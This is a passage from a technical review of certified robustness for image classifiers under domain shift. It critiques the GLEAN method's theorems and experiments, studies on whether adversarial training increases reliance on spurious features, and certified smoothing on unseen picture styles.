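and let the training adjust A. If A is a 2 × 2 matrix with t and −t off the diagonal, for example, Q is a rotation by twice the arctangent of t, so t = 1 gives a quarter turn. Between the linear layers, an operation called GroupSort divides the values into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. Sorting never moves two inputs further apart.

A rotation cannot discard a spurious feature such as colour, because it preserves all distances, but sorting can. Suppose a group contains the red and green brightness of one pixel. A red pixel has the values (1, 0) and a green one (0, 1), and sorting turns both into (0, 1). GLEAN's architecture therefore allows an encoder to ignore the difference between red and green, but does not favour encoders that do.

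The IRM penalty is supposed to do that. On coloured MNIST, Qiao and colleagues train for 500 passes over the data and give the penalty a weight of only 1 for the first 100, so that the network first learns to read the images. They then raise the weight to 10,000. They also add noise to z during training to prepare the last layer for the noise added during certification.

Sampling is unnecessary in all of GLEAN's tests, because they have two classes and GLEAN's last layer is linear. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, and that the certified radius equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary. The 100,000 noisy copies therefore only estimate the distance from z to a flat boundary, which one run of the network would give exactly. GLEAN is in effect a Lipschitz classifier whose radius is the size of its score, like the two-bit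 predictors in the previous section. Sampling also limits the radius to 0.46 at σ = 0.12 and 0.95 at σ = 0.25, the two noise levels in the main results.

### The first theorem

Qiao and colleagues present two theorems as a guarantee of certified robustness across domains. Theorem 1 states that, for a representation z from one domain and a representation z′ from another, the smoothed last layer outputs the same class at z + δ and z′ + δ for every perturbation δ smaller than R_z.

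The formal statement does not specify how z and z′ are related. In their explanation, Qiao and colleagues apply it to two images with identical representations. It is then true, but only because the same function gives the same output for the same input. The proof attempts more. It takes any two images from different domains with the same prediction, and argues in two steps:

- Because P(Y|C) is the same in both domains, the last layer assigns z and z′ to the same class.
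- If noise does not change the distribution of the last layer's output, noisy copies of z and z′ fall into that class equally often. The two radii are then equal.

The first step assumes that the trained network has learned P(Y|C), which describes how labels depend on causal factors, but the network may have learned a different relation. The second step assumes the result to be proved, because the certified radius depends on how often noise changes the predicted class.

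A one-dimensional example shows that the conclusion can be false. If the last layer outputs the sign of z, the points 0.1 and 0.6, one from each domain, get the same class. With noise at σ = 0.25, about 66% of the noisy copies of the first point stay positive, against 99% for the second, which gives certified radii of 0.1 and 0.6. A shift of −0.3, which is within the second point's radius, moves the points to −0.2 and 0.3 and changes only the first prediction. Since GLEAN's last layer is linear, the same can happen in GLEAN whenever an image in the new domain lies closer to the boundary than its counterpart in the old one.

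A weaker statement is true. If two representations have the same class, their certified radii differ by at most the distance ε between them. So if one representation has radius R, any other within ε < R of it has a radius of at least R − ε. In the example, ε is 0.5, so the radius of 0.6 guarantees the other representation a radius of at least 0.1, which is exactly the radius it has.

This version could support a claim about certified accuracy. Every domain of coloured MNIST has the same mix of shapes and labels, so we can pair each digit in one domain with a digit in another that differs only in colour. If recolouring a digit never changed GLEAN's score by more than 0.1, certified accuracy at radius 0.1 would be at least 55.8% under any other mix of colours, because GLEAN reached 55.8% at radius 0.2 in the test domain. Qiao and colleagues did not measure how much recolouring changes the score.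 We can't derive this from the invariance assumption, because it constrains the labels and not the encoder.

### The second theorem

Theorem 2 converts the radius around the representation into a radius around the image. Its smoothed classifier returns the class that the network predicts most often when noise is added to the image, but the theorem derives the radius from noise added to the representation. Smoothing over the image and smoothing over the representation give two different classifiers, which can disagree.

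For example, let the encoder output z = |x|, which has L = 1, and let the last layer output 1 if its input is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Take x = 0 and σ = 1. With noise on the representation, 69% of the noisy copies are classified as 0, which gives a radius of 0.5. Theorem 2 implies that the classifier with noise on the image also outputs 0 everywhere within 0.5 of x. But 62% of noisy images have an absolute value above 0.5, so that classifier outputs 1 at x itself.

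Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the smoothed classifier with noise on the representation throughout. Qiao and colleagues also describe adding noise to the representation in their experiments, so the mistake affects the theorem but not the reported radii.

GLEAN's certificates are therefore valid for each image in any domain, and would be even if the encoder had learned only colour. A certified radius transfers between domains only if the encoder maps images with the same causal factors to the same point, or at least to points with the same score. The experiments test whether GLEAN's encoder comes close to this.

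### Three reversed correlations

The experiments use three data sets with the same design. The spurious feature matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

- Coloured MNIST has 25,000 digits in each training domain and 10,000 in the test domain.
- CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether a person is smiling, and the spurious feature is blond hair. Most smiling people in the training domains are not blond, while most in the test domain are. The test domain has 4,000 photographs.
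- DomainNet contains pictures of objects in six styles, of which Qiao and colleagues used clip art and sketches. The task is to separate animals from vehicles. In training, most of the animals are clip art and most of the vehicles are sketches, and the test domain reverses this. It has only 200 pictures.

Qiao and colleagues compared GLEAN with four versions of randomized smoothing that add noise to the image. The simplest, "Gaussian", trains on noisy images as Cohen and colleagues did. MACER also rewards large certified radii during training. SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier, and Consistency penalizes predictions that vary between noisy copies of an image.

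The table compares GLEAN's results in the test domains with the highest value any of the four baselines reached. The last column gives calculated values for a classifier that assigns every image the same class. All three test domains are balanced, so this classifier is right half the time, always with the maximum radius.

| Data set and noise level | Accuracy: GLEAN | Accuracy: best baseline | ACR: GLEAN | ACR: best baseline | ACR: constant answer |
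|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, σ = 0.12 | 64.3% | 27.2% | 0.247 | 0.052 | 0.229 |
| CelebA, σ = 0.12 | 62% | 31% | 0.233 | 0.122 | 0.229 |
| DomainNet, σ = 0.12 | 63% | 33% | 0.209 | 0.127 | 0.229 |
| Coloured MNIST, σ = 0.25 | 66.1% | 17.7% | 0.410 | 0.100 | 0.476 |
| CelebA, σ = 0.25 | 56% | 32% | 0.377 | 0.200 | 0.476 |
| DomainNet, σ = 0.25 | 53% | 33% | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.476 |

GLEAN has the highest accuracy and ACR of the trained methods in every row. However, the baselines do worse than random guessing because they follow a correlation that the test domain reverses, so a method can beat them by a wide margin just by ignoring the spurious feature. The constant classifier has a higher ACR than GLEAN in four of the six rows, and GLEAN is ahead by only 0.004 on CelebA at σ = 0.12.

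Such a classifier is useless, and its high score mainly confirms that ACR is a poor measure. Certified accuracy at fixed radii is more informative. At σ = 0.12, GLEAN's certified accuracy stays above the constant classifier's 50% for small perturbations, up to a radius of 0.30 on coloured MNIST, 0.25 on CelebA and 0.15 on DomainNet. On DomainNet at σ = 0.25, where its accuracy is 53%, GLEAN seems to have stopped relying on style without learning much about animals and vehicles.

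The accuracy on coloured MNIST is easier to judge because earlier results exist. Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% with IRM and no certificate, and 73.0% with a network that saw only grey images. Qiao and colleagues probably kept the random label flips that limit a shape-based rule to 75%, since their own smoothed classifier reached only 72% on plain MNIST. GLEAN's 64.3% and 66.1% are therefore close to IRM's result, so the certificate lowers accuracy only slightly on this task.

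### Accuracy and radius

ACR is accuracy multiplied by the average radius among correct answers, so we can work out which of the two improved. On CelebA at σ = 0.12, GLEAN is twice as accurate as the Gaussian baseline, but the average radius of its correct answers is slightly smaller (0.38 against 0.39). On DomainNet, its average radius is 0.33, against 0.45 for MACER. The whole gain on these two datasets comes from accuracy. Coloured MNIST is the only dataset where GLEAN also has a larger average radius than the baseline with the next-highest ACR, SmoothAdv (0.38 against 0.19).

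At larger radii, GLEAN can do worse than the baselines. On DomainNet at σ = 0.25, it certifies 13% of the pictures correctly at radius 0.9, while Consistency certifies 24%. Qiao and colleagues consider the baselines' results at such radii nearly meaningless because those methods have low accuracy at every radius. Their objection is reasonable. Consistency's certified accuracy on DomainNet falls only from 26% to 24% as the radius grows, as if noise could no longer change the network's answer for each picture.

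Consistency's results on coloured MNIST resemble those of the colour-only classifier imagined in the first section, which would certify 10% of the test images correctly at radius 0.9. Consistency certified 10.7% correctly at radius 0 and 10.1% at radius 0.9, so it had learned a very stable rule that was wrong for about nine images in ten.

The full results also cast doubt on the first section's explanation that a conflict between colour and shape makes even correct predictions less stable. The average radius of 0.33 among correct answers on coloured MNIST, against 0.51 on plain digits, was calculated from an accuracy of 21% for ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.25. But the detailed table lists an accuracy of 11.7% for the Gaussian baseline at the same noise level, with almost the same ACR. The average radius is then 0.64, larger than on plain digits. The certified accuracies at other radii fit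 the lower accuracy figure. Most of the few correct answers are probably for images whose colour happens to match the label, and noise barely disturbs colour. This baseline's certified accuracy would then be lower only because it classifies fewer images correctly.

### What the comparison can establish

All three tests suit IRM. Each has one main spurious feature with two values, and the IRM penalty relies on the fact that this feature's correlation with the label differs between the two training domains. The test domains also contain nothing that was absent from training. DomainNet has six styles, but the test domain uses only two, and both appear in training in different proportions. The experiment therefore does not show how GLEAN would perform on an unfamiliar style, or on a hospital that differs from the training hospitals in many ways at once.

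None of the baselines has an invariance penalty or uses information about which training domain an image came from, so comparing against them doesn't show whether certifying through the representation has any advantage in a new domain. A fairer comparison, with an ordinary smoothed classifier that has the same penalty and is certified with noise on the image, would show this.

Every percentage for CelebA and DomainNet is a whole number, across five methods, ten radii and two noise levels, which suggests that Qiao and colleagues certified only about 100 images from each dataset. With 100 images, an accuracy of 63% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The 30-point gap between GLEAN and the best baseline is still far too large to be chance, but an accuracy of 53% is indistinguishable from guessing, and an ACR of 0.275 is not clearly better than one of 0.244. Qiao and colleagues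 omit the variance of their results because, they say, it is far smaller than the differences between methods, which is hard to accept for these two ACRs.

A more basic omission is that the results tables list certified accuracy only in the test domains. A classifier that satisfied the four assumptions for carry-over would have the same certified accuracy in every domain of coloured MNIST, because the mix of shapes is the same. Without the figures for the training domains, we can tell that GLEAN does better than the baselines after the shift, but not how much certified accuracy it lost. Its accuracy in the test domain is 9 to 11 points below the 75% limit. This could be because GLEAN still uses colour a little, or because it classifies shapes imperfectly in every domain.

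The existing test images could help separate these explanations. A tenth of them have the colour that usually went with their label in training, and the rest have the other colour. If the encoder ignores colour, certified accuracy at each radius should be the same in both groups. If it is much higher in the smaller group, GLEAN still depends on colour, whatever its overall result.

### The penalty and the Lipschitz constraint

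Qiao and colleagues removed the parts of GLEAN one at a time. Removing the IRM penalty clearly lowered certified accuracy on all three data sets. Increasing the penalty's weight helped up to about 10,000 on coloured MNIST and about 1,000 on CelebA, but made little difference beyond that. They used a weight of 10,000 for all three data sets. If they chose it using the test domains, as was done in the original IRM experiment, the results are somewhat optimistic, but the plateau suggests that the exact value did not matter much.

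Removing the Lipschitz constraint made much less difference. The constrained network was slightly better on coloured MNIST and better on CelebA, but worse on DomainNet. Most of GLEAN's advantage therefore comes from IRM, and the constraint mainly serves to make the certificate valid.

The comparison with the unconstrained network is also hard to interpret, because that network's radii depend on the scale of its representations and cannot be converted into radii for the image. The method of Ye, Zhu and colleagues has the same problem. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the unconstrained version has no guarantee, and say that its better performance on DomainNet cannot be proved. The same caution should apply to its worse results on the two other data sets.

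The constraint limits how fast the representation can change as the pixels change, whether the change affects a digit's shape or its colour. It therefore does not ensure the use of causal factors, although they say it does when explaining its benefit on coloured MNIST.

They suggest that accuracy fell on DomainNet because the constraint restricts what the network can learn, which matters more for complicated images. Results from Zeng and colleagues support this explanation. They replaced some of the shortcut connections in an 18-layer network with orthogonal blocks and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 without noise. Accuracy was 93.2% with one of 18 connections replaced, 91.3% with five, 86.9% with nine and 79.4% with thirteen. They attribute the drop partly to limited expressive power and partly to the difficulty of training deep orthogonal networks, which cannot use batch normalization, a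 standard way to stabilize training. GLEAN constrains every layer of its encoder, though its networks have only three or four layers.

Newer designs may lessen this drawback. Hu and colleagues, who scaled Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters, dropped convolutions and adjusted the orthogonal matrices directly during training, without a construction such as the Cayley transform. Nobody appears to have combined such an encoder with an invariance penalty.

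No one appears to have replicated GLEAN or published a certified successor as of December 2026, although Qiao and colleagues released their code. The closest later work, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), introduces a defence called HICAT, which trains a network to represent an object and its background separately and to use the background only where it is informative. Against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, HICAT kept 54.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.9% on ImageNet, one to two percentage points more than an earlier method, DHAT. These figures measure resistance to known attacks on the usual benchmarks and include no certificates, so GLEAN's three constructed reversals remain the only direct test of a certified classifier trained to rely on causal factors.

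## Whether training for robustness increases reliance on spurious features

GLEAN uses an invariance penalty to remove spurious features because its certificate cannot remove them. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that training against attacks can increase a network's reliance on spurious features. Some researchers have expected robustness training to reduce this reliance by itself, reasoning that if attacks succeed because a network uses spurious features, a network that withstands attacks should depend more on causal factors.

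### Vulnerability as a causal failure

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) treats an image of a digit as caused by the digit's identity together with other factors. A valid attack can change some of these factors, such as position and rotation, but not others, such as the writer's style. On this account, ordinary networks are vulnerable because they overfit to the nuisance factors that an attack can change.

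Zhang, Zhang and Li's remedy is a model called deep CAMA, which learns how the label and other factors together produce an image. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the label most likely to have produced a given image, and it can adapt to new manipulations from unlabelled test images. On MNIST, it handled shifted digits better than an ordinary network, including shifts in a direction absent from training, and was more resistant to two standard gradient-based attacks. However, they acknowledge that their design excludes gradient-based attacks, because these depend on the label and on the network under attack. The theory therefore does not cover the results against such attacks.

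*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) addresses these attacks directly, using a causal graph that resembles the one behind GLEAN, with content as the causal factors and style as the spurious features. Content and style are independent in general but become correlated once the image is known, so a network can use style to predict the label. An imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style itself. The paper argues that it instead changes the correlation between style and the label, and concludes that the network is vulnerable because it focuses on this spurious correlation.

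The method adds a term to adversarial training that keeps the relation between style and label the same for attacked and clean images. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 51.9% with standard adversarial training to 54.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.6% to 80.4%.

This is weak evidence for the causal explanation. The method estimates style, rather than observing it, from directions in the network's representation that the classifier does not use, and the experiments do not check whether these directions correspond to backgrounds or textures. The method also takes the relation between style and label in the clean data as the standard that attacked images should match, so a network could meet that standard perfectly and still use pasture to recognize cows. The experiments measure accuracy under attack on the usual benchmarks, with no change of domain.

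### Fragile features and spurious features

The causal accounts assume that the features an attacker exploits are spurious. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) suggests that these features may include backgrounds, colours and camera angles. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, treats "non-robust" and "spurious" as names for the same features.

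A feature can be fragile without being spurious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that networks respond to small, highly predictive parts of the object itself, such as a cat's whiskers, and that attackers can exploit these. Spurious features can also be robust, since invisible changes to an image cannot turn a green pasture into a desert.

Robust training discards features that small perturbations can reverse, whether they are causal or spurious. Suppose each of 100 features averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum identifies the class 84% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can reverse the averages and cut accuracy to 16%, so a robust classifier has to ignore these features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes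 a general theorem that, for some distributions, every robust classifier must give up many weakly predictive features and accept lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Robust training removes a spurious correlation, as the causal accounts predict, if the 100 features are artefacts of one hospital's scanner, but it removes causal information if they are fine details of a tumour.

### Why an attacker can make a spurious feature useful

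Moayeri and colleagues analyse linear regression with Gaussian features, where a model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of the features. The causal features, which they call core features, determine Y up to Gaussian noise. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information about Y once those are known, so ordinary training with unlimited data gives them zero weight.

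Let θ be the list of weights and ε the attacker's budget. The worst perturbation of an input increases the absolute error by ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q measures the size of the weights. For ℓ2 attacks, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Squaring the increased error and averaging over the data gives the loss under attack:

L = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)².

Here σ_θ² is the ordinary squared error, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The constant c₁ appears because the average absolute value of a Gaussian error is 0.80 times its standard deviation.

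For example, suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Y equals the core feature plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table compares the best model that uses only the core feature with one that uses both.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Loss under attack | Squared error at correlation 0.8 | Squared error at correlation −0.8 | Largest change an attack can cause in the output |
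|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0 | 0.322 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.47 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.302 | 0.026 | 0.154 | 0.41 |

The second model has a larger ordinary error but a smaller loss under attack, so adversarial training favors it. Weights of 0.8 and 0.15 give a still smaller loss, about 0.292. Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game. An attacker can concentrate the whole budget on the core features if the model uses only those, but has to divide it if the model also uses spurious features.

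In a domain where the correlation is −0.8, the second model's squared error rises about sixfold and its loss under attack rises to 0.58, while the core-only model's stays at 0.32. The limit of 0.41 on the change in output depends only on the weights, so it holds in both domains. In the new domain, the second model therefore has the stronger stability guarantee but much worse predictions.

The argument depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker may change every feature by up to ε, so changing one feature does not reduce how much the attacker can change another. The size of the weights is then the sum of their absolute values. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 allow a change of 0.5 in the output, and the loss is 0.405. The core-only model still has a loss of 0.322, because the two measures of weight size agree when only one weight is nonzero. A unit of weight on either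 feature now lets the attacker change the output by the same amount, but it reduces the error more on the core feature, so the best model ignores the spurious one.

This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are ten times as large, a weight of 0.02 contributes as much to the prediction as 0.2 did before, and the loss falls to 0.300, below that of the core-only model. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favors a spurious feature when perturbations large enough to corrupt the core features are too small to disrupt it.

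Under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, an attack's effect depends only on the largest weight, so the incentive to spread weight across features is strongest. Moayeri and colleagues found in simulations that, under ℓ1 attacks with a large budget, the spurious features' share of the squared weights levelled off at their share of all features, so the model no longer favoured core features. When they disturbed the spurious correlations at test time, performance consistently fell more for models trained on all features than for models restricted to core features.

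### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on photographs by comparing ordinary ImageNet networks with twenty adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks covered two sizes (ResNet18 and ResNet50), two attack norms (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five attack budgets for each norm.

The first comparison used two test sets. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. These affect both object and background and preserve the correlation between them. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects at home, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet, from 75.8% to 56.1% for ResNet50 at the largest ℓ2 budget, so the study divided accuracy on each test set by ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was roughly the same for all networks on ImageNet-C,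 but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained networks.

This pattern fits the theory, but ObjectNet changes viewpoint as well as background, and a weaker network might lose a larger share of its accuracy on any unusual photograph. ImageNet-9 isolates the background better. It sorts pictures into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two versions is called the background gap. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger gap than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. For the ResNet50 with the largest ℓ2 budget, random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

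The results on Waterbirds were similar. This data set consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. The study kept each network's encoder fixed and trained a new final layer on these pictures. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than the ordinary network when going from matching to mismatched backgrounds.

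Another test compared the effects of adding noise to the object and to the background. As the ℓ2 training budget grew, networks became less sensitive to noise in the object relative to noise in the background. For ℓ∞ training, this happened on a data set with ten broad classes but not on one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 fine-grained classes, so a smaller perturbation can make one background resemble another. That would match the role of scale in the linear model.

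The evidence for ℓ2 training is thus fairly consistent, while five or six models out of ten is about what chance would produce. Lower accuracy could confound both results. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how the size and position of objects affect ImageNet models, cites earlier work that found that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Part of the reason adversarially trained networks use backgrounds more might therefore be that they are worse at recognizing objects. The study also cites a finding that training data influence reliance on spurious features more than the training method does.

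### A spurious feature that improves robustness

In the last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tested the reverse: whether a spurious correlation can make an ordinarily trained network harder to attack. They tinted the CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25 to every pixel in one colour channel, making most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener. The more closely the tint correlated with the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlation. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. Changes in brightness had a similar effect, as did natural backgrounds in ImageNet-9.

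The size of the tint explains this. A change of 0.25 across the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of up to 8, far more than an imperceptible perturbation. Although the tint is spurious, an attacker can't remove it, so a network can rely on it even under attack. If the tints were swapped in a new domain, relying on them would cause errors.

Moayeri and colleagues call the tinting experiment contrived and acknowledge that the features they study may differ from the imperceptible ones at fault in the causal accounts. Their theorem assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits backgrounds better than the colour of an object. It also concerns the expected loss, not training on a finite sample. In some cases, models relied less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training than after ordinary training, which the theory does not explain.

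### When robust training reduces spurious reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) look for the conditions under which the tradeoff disappears. Their model has a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that does so with a fixed probability. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters and is easier to learn when the clusters are further apart. To keep the mathematics tractable, they train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data, and train a second classifier on the result. They then compare the two classifiers on data without the spurious correlation.

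Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core feature and the correlation was strong. ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy over a broad range of conditions when the correlation was moderate. They also raised it under a strong correlation if the core feature was easier to learn. The few improvements from ℓ2 perturbations were scattered and looked like noise.

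The norms may have different effects because their attacks distribute the perturbation differently across features. An ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the core feature has the larger weight, the attack damages it most and makes the spurious feature relatively more useful. An ℓ∞ attack changes both features by the same amount, which removes a larger share of whichever signal is smaller.

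Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step, gave matching results. But all the experiments used synthetic data with two features, and the main theoretical comparison used a perturbation budget of only 0.01. Wang, Pan and Wang say it is still hard to measure how easily a network can learn each feature in real images, so no one can yet use these conditions to predict the effect on a hospital's scans.

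There is also contrary evidence from real data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped models generalize under distribution shift, and cites other work that found gains under several kinds of shift, including correlation shift.

### One perturbation for each domain

In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) try to use perturbations to learn invariant features. For small perturbations, adversarial training amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to changes in each image. IRMv1 instead penalizes how strongly a domain's average loss responds to rescaling all the network's output scores. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs with no bias terms,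 multiplying every score by 1.01 has the same effect as multiplying every pixel by 1.01. The IRMv1 penalty therefore also measures how strongly the loss responds to a perturbation that brightens all of a domain's images together.

This led Xin and colleagues to domain-wise adversarial training (DAT). For each training domain, DAT looks for the single perturbation that most increases the average loss when added to all the domain's images. They expect such a perturbation to capture what the images share, such as a grassy background, more than the details of individual objects. The table gives accuracy in percent on unattacked images. Coloured MNIST and NICO (objects in different contexts) show mainly correlation shift, while PACS and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different locations) show mainly diversity shift.

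| Training method | Coloured MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial training, one perturbation per image | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
| DAT | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

The coloured MNIST figures are averages over three choices of test domain, so they are higher than the earlier figures for the reversed domain alone. DAT has a large advantage over ordinary training only on coloured MNIST. On NICO its lead is 0.5 points, with a reported uncertainty of 1.7. In a separate test, the networks were trained on ImageNet pictures with backgrounds from the correct class, then tested on pictures with random backgrounds. DAT reached 72.6% and ordinary training 71.9%, a difference of about 30 pictures out of 4,185.

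Standard adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary training on both correlation-shift tasks and slightly better on PACS. Xin and colleagues suggest that perturbing images one at a time misses what varies between domains and may damage the invariant features. The difference between tasks could partly explain the conflicting results above, if the studies that found benefits mostly tested unfamiliar conditions and those that found harm tested changed correlations.

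DAT does not necessarily protect against attacks on single images. If brightening a certain pixel increases the loss for half of a domain's images and decreases it by the same amount for the other half, the effects cancel when averaged over the domain. A network could then incur no domain-wise penalty and still be easy to fool on every image.

### Certified training

All twenty of Moayeri and colleagues' robust networks were adversarially trained, and none has a certificate. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether certified training increases reliance on spurious features compared with ordinary training. *CTBENCH* (2024) comes closest. It tests certified networks on corrupted digits, but the corruptions do not change any spurious correlation.

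The linear model suggests what to expect from randomized smoothing, whose base classifiers train on noisy inputs. If training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 to both features in the two-feature example, the average squared error on noisy inputs equals the ordinary squared error plus 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights. The best weights are then about 0.66 for the core feature and 0.22 for the spurious one, which would get no weight without noise. The spurious feature gains weight because it acts as a second noisy measurement of almost the same quantity, which helps average out the noise. When the correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8, the squared error on clean inputs rises from 0.05 to 0.29, while the best core-only model's error stays at 0.05.

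The effect of noise also depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If the feature's values were a tenth as large, the same noise would obscure it, and training would give it almost no influence. Noise should therefore discourage reliance on faint scanner artefacts but encourage reliance on colour or landscape. The GLEAN experiment provides weak evidence of this on coloured MNIST, where the best smoothed baseline was less accurate in the reversed domain at the higher noise level, though accuracy barely changed on the other two data sets.

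Training that rewards large certified radii, as MACER does, can create the same incentive in classification. In the earlier example with a causal coordinate x₁ and a spurious coordinate x₂, the causal rule had the higher certified accuracy at radius 0.4. At radius 0.6, its certified accuracy is zero, because the two values of x₁ are only 1 apart, which limits its radius to 0.5. The mixed rule, which also uses x₂, still certifies the inputs whose coordinates agree, which are 90% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. Its average certified radius in the source domain is 0.63, compared with 0.50 for the causal rule, but it falls to 0.27 in the target domain. Choosing between the rules by average certified radius on source data would therefore favor the mixed rule, even though its certified accuracy does not transfer.

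## Measurements of certified models on unseen domains

Two studies from 2022 certified ordinary smoothed classifiers, trained without causal methods, on data from unseen domains. One tested them on new styles of picture and data from a new hospital, and the other added fog, blur and noise to familiar photographs. The networks are small by today's standards, but few comparable measurements seem to have appeared since.

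### From three styles of picture to a fourth

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained a classifier on three of the styles, certified it on images in the fourth, and averaged the results over all four choices of held-out style. Their main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, to which they applied standard training on PACS images with random noise or deformations.

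For pixel changes they used standard randomized smoothing. For geometric changes they used DeformRS, which classifies many randomly deformed copies of an image instead of noisy ones. The certified radius then limits the size of the deformation, for example the angle of a rotation. Suppose the random angles are spread evenly between −σ and σ. Turning the image by a further angle δ replaces a share δ/(2σ) of the copies, which can lower pA and raise pB by at most that share. The answer therefore stays the same up to an angle of

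R = σ(pA − pB).

With σ = 30°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the classifier's prediction stays the same under any rotation below 24°. Alhamoud and colleagues also certified translation, scaling, affine maps (which can also shear the image) and smooth warps.

For pixel changes, the ACR was only about 6% lower in the unseen style than in the training styles, and much of the certified robustness to geometric changes also remained. A stronger network, the transformer ViT-Base, had a higher ACR in the unseen style for every kind of change.

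Their explanation is that a network trained on noisy or deformed images learns to ignore the noise or deformation, and that this ability carries over to new styles. To test this, they compared the accuracy of networks with and without such training on altered images. The table gives some of the results, in percent. The affine maps and rotations are the strongest they tried.

| Change to the images | Not trained on it: source | Not trained on it: target | Trained on it: source | Trained on it: target |
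|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.25 | 60.3 | 52.7 | 91.4 | 75.1 |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 23.6 | 21.2 | 86.4 | 68.7 |
| Affine maps | 36.0 | 28.4 | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| Rotation | 69.0 | 57.8 | 89.3 | 62.1 |

The explanation fits the noise results well. At σ = 0.5, training on noise adds 63 points in the source styles and 48 in the target, so about three-quarters of the benefit transfers. Training on rotations adds 20 points in the source styles but only 4 in the target. The difference may be because noise looks much the same in every style, while recognizing a tilted sketch requires knowing what sketches look like.

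### Lost accuracy behind a stable radius

The 6% figure is hard to reconcile with this table. At σ = 0.25, accuracy falls from 91.4% to 75.1%, a relative loss of 18%. Whether the ACR reflects that loss depends on whether the average includes errors. Alhamoud and colleagues describe it as the average certified radius "of correctly classified samples", but also say they follow Zhai and colleagues, who average over the whole test set and count errors as zero.

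If wrong answers count as having zero radius, the average radius among correct answers would have to be about 14% larger in the target style than in the source styles for the overall average to fall by only 6%. This could happen if the pictures that stay correct are mostly easy ones. But raising the noise from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by 11 points in the target style and 7 in the source styles, which suggests that predictions are less stable in the target style.

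The figures fit better if the average covers correct answers only. In that case, the radius of those answers shrank by 6% while accuracy fell by 18%, and an ACR that counts errors as zero would have fallen by about 23%. This estimate is rough because the accuracies come from single noisy copies rather than the smoothed classifier. It still suggests that most of the loss on PACS was in accuracy and that the published 6% excludes it.

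Alhamoud and colleagues tested two measures of how different the new images look from the training images, and neither predicted the change in ACR. One was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features that a pretrained network computes from two sets of images. The other was a variant of FID based on a more robust network. Photographs were furthest from the other three styles, with an FID of 34.3, yet the ACR for translation was 0.1 higher on photographs than on the training styles.

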